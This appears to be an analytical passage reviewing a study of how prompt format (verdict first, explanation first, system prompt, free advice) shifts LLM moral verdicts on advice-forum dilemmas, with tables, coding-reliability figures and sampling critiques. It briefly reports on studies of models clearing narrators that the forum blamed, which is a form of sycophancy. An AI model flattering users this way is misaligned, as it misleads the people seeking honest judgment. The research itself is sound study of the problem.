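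To compare formats, they selected 1,200 texts, of which 100 were original posts and 1,100 were edited versions. On the original posts, this is how often each model's verdict differed from its verdict-first one:

| Model | Explanation first | System prompt | Free advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
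| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Free advice changed the most verdicts in every model. The system prompt changed from 11% of verdicts for Claude to 39% for GPT-4.1.

The two headline figures cover all 1,200 texts. In the first, the formats with labels agreed with each other in 67.6% of cases (kappa 0.55). This figure probably refers only to the explanation-first and system-prompt formats, because the appendix implies an average of about 73% over all three pairs of formats.

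Only 35.7% of cases had the same verdict across "all three protocols", which appear to be explanation first, system prompt and free advice. The three formats with labels gave matching verdicts in about 61% of cases, so much of the drop to 35.7% comes from the free advice or from how it was coded.

### Verdict before or after the explanation

A model can draw on its explanation to reach a verdict only if it writes the explanation first. Otherwise, the explanation may merely justify a choice already made. Asking for the explanation first changed more than a fifth of verdicts, but the share that blamed only one side fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.2%, so many of the changes must have cancelled out.

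Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the task. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), models that reasoned before deciding chose more often to save a group over an individual. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five newer model families with and without a thinking mode. Thinking changed 1% of verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for Qwen3.5. These rates are lower partly because the study offered only two verdicts and took the majority of three answers in each mode.

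Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also gave the three formats with labels to four reasoning models. If reasoning through a dilemma led a model to a stable verdict, the format should have mattered less. In the two comparisons between closely matched models, agreement across formats was only slightly higher with reasoning. All three verdicts matched in 69.2% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. The figures were 61.3% for DeepSeek R1 and 58.6% for V3, the model it is based on. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1 (78.4% against 58.9%), but those two models differ in more than reasoning.

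Three of the reasoning models show the text they write before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash searched 9,831 of these traces for signs that a model had checked or reconsidered its judgment. Where this happened in all three formats, the verdicts matched in 37.9% of cases, compared with 76.2% where it never happened. Different models tended to check themselves on the same texts, which suggests that hard dilemmas led to both the checking and the disagreement, so the first probably did not cause the second. The measure is also questionable, because the main text reports checking in 45.8% of traces and the appendix in 85.6%.

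### Which way the blame moved

Verdicts blamed the narrator alone 38.2% of the time in the verdict-first format, but only 9.2% of the time in free advice. The free-advice replies tended to offer support and practical suggestions, and GPT-4.1-mini coded 21.0% of the replies to the original posts as containing no verdict.

The published figures allow a rough breakdown of how the free replies compared with the verdict-first labels:

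| Coded free reply | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 45% |
| No verdict | 21% |
| Different verdict, but the same on whether the narrator was at fault | 16% |
| Cleared a narrator whom the label had blamed | 16% |
| Blamed a narrator whom the label had cleared | 2% |

The shares are approximate because the first two come from the original posts and the others from counts for the whole sample. They show that many of the 55% of verdicts that changed would make little difference to the narrator. Of the replies that reversed the narrator's position, 775 cleared the narrator and 100 blamed them.

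Newer models sometimes blame narrators in free replies. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, collected replies to about 1,900 posts whose narrators the forum had blamed. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash blamed the narrator in about half of their replies, and Llama 4 Scout did so in just under a fifth. An earlier study, *ELEPHANT* (2025), found that eight models cleared such narrators 42% of the time on average. Neither result isolates the effect of the format, because that would require labelled verdicts from the same models on the same posts.

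### Coding advice into five categories

Two people coded a sample of the free replies, chosen to include many ambiguous ones. They chose the same code out of five 66.1% of the time (kappa 0.57). They agreed 88.7% of the time on whether the reply blamed the narrator (kappa 0.76).

GPT-4.1-mini did worse with five categories, matching one person on 47.5% of the replies and the other on 55.9%. On ambiguous replies like these, coding errors alone could make about half of the verdicts appear to change. The error rate should be lower on ordinary replies, but nobody measured it there.

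The coder was also clearly biased towards finding no verdict, which it did in 40% of the sample, compared with 15% to 19% for the two people. If it overcounted by the same proportion elsewhere, the true share of free replies without a verdict would be 8% to 10% instead of 21%. It agreed well with both people on whether the narrator was at fault (kappas of 0.79 to 0.90), so the shift away from blaming narrators is better supported than the 55% figure.

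Replies that have to choose between two courses of action are much easier to code than free moral advice. Two models coded 99.3% of the replies to such dilemmas in Huang's study the same way. GPT-4 was almost as reliable at coding the open-ended political answers in Röttger and colleagues' study, where the prompts demanded a clear stance. A coder of free moral advice has to decide whether the reply makes a judgment, whether it blames the narrator and whether it blames anyone else. If two coders agree 90% of the time on each of these and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three only 73% of the time.

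The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) gives an example in which a narrator refuses to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for a sister with social anxiety. Claude Haiku chose "Not the Asshole", which the prompt defined to mean that the other party was to blame, but its explanation described the sister's request as reasonable. Someone coding only the explanation could easily choose "no one at fault", and the verdict would then appear to have changed within a single reply.

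To avoid some of these problems, Isley and colleagues had a judge model compare replies to first-person and third-person versions of a post on a narrower question: which reply assigned less fault to the narrator for the act in question, or were they equivalent? "You are in the wrong" and "everyone is in the wrong" could then count as the same judgment of the narrator. Some pairs were still debatable. In one, a pupil wanted a friend to pay for a phone that broke when the friend tackled the pupil for a ball. One reply said the pupil was in the wrong, while the other said that asking was not wrong but that expecting payment put the responsibility in the wrong place. The judge model treated them as equivalent.

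Annotators agree more when the question is clear in other moral coding too. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people annotated the same 100 dilemmas. Their kappa was 0.92 on whether the person described would benefit, but only about 0.32 to 0.36 on which action was preferable.

### A sample with many hard cases

The 1,200 texts included 300 for each of the four main verdicts, based on GPT-4.1's first answer. The forum's verdicts are far less balanced. The highest-scoring comment sets a post's official verdict, and in the 10,826 earlier posts that Sachdeva and van Nuenen studied, 76.4% of these comments blamed the other party. Only about 2% blamed everyone and about 2% blamed no one, but these two verdicts made up half of the 1,200 texts.

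The weighting of verdict types affects the average because verdicts that blamed the other party were the most stable. About 40.5% of them changed in at least one of the four formats, compared with about 80% of each other type. The average is 71% if all types count equally. On the full set of posts, 55.6% of the models' verdicts blamed the other party, and weighting by that share lowers the average to about 58%. Using the forum's share, 76.4%, would lower it to about 50%.

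The rates for repeated runs and small edits came from the full set of posts, so comparing them with the results for the balanced sample exaggerates the effect of the format. Repeating one format several times on the same 1,200 texts would have given a fairer baseline.

Balancing the sample between blamed and cleared narrators could also affect the direction in which blame appears to move. Suppose one format clears the narrator in 750 of 1,000 posts, and a second format reverses 25 verdicts in each direction. The totals stay the same, but 10% of the blamed narrators are now cleared and only 3.3% of the cleared ones are now blamed. A sample with equal numbers of each would therefore show three times as many changes in the narrator's favour as against. The explanation-first and system-prompt formats produced about that ratio, with 940 narrators newly cleared and 295 newly blamed. The ratio for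 free advice was nearly eight to one, which the sampling alone is unlikely to explain.
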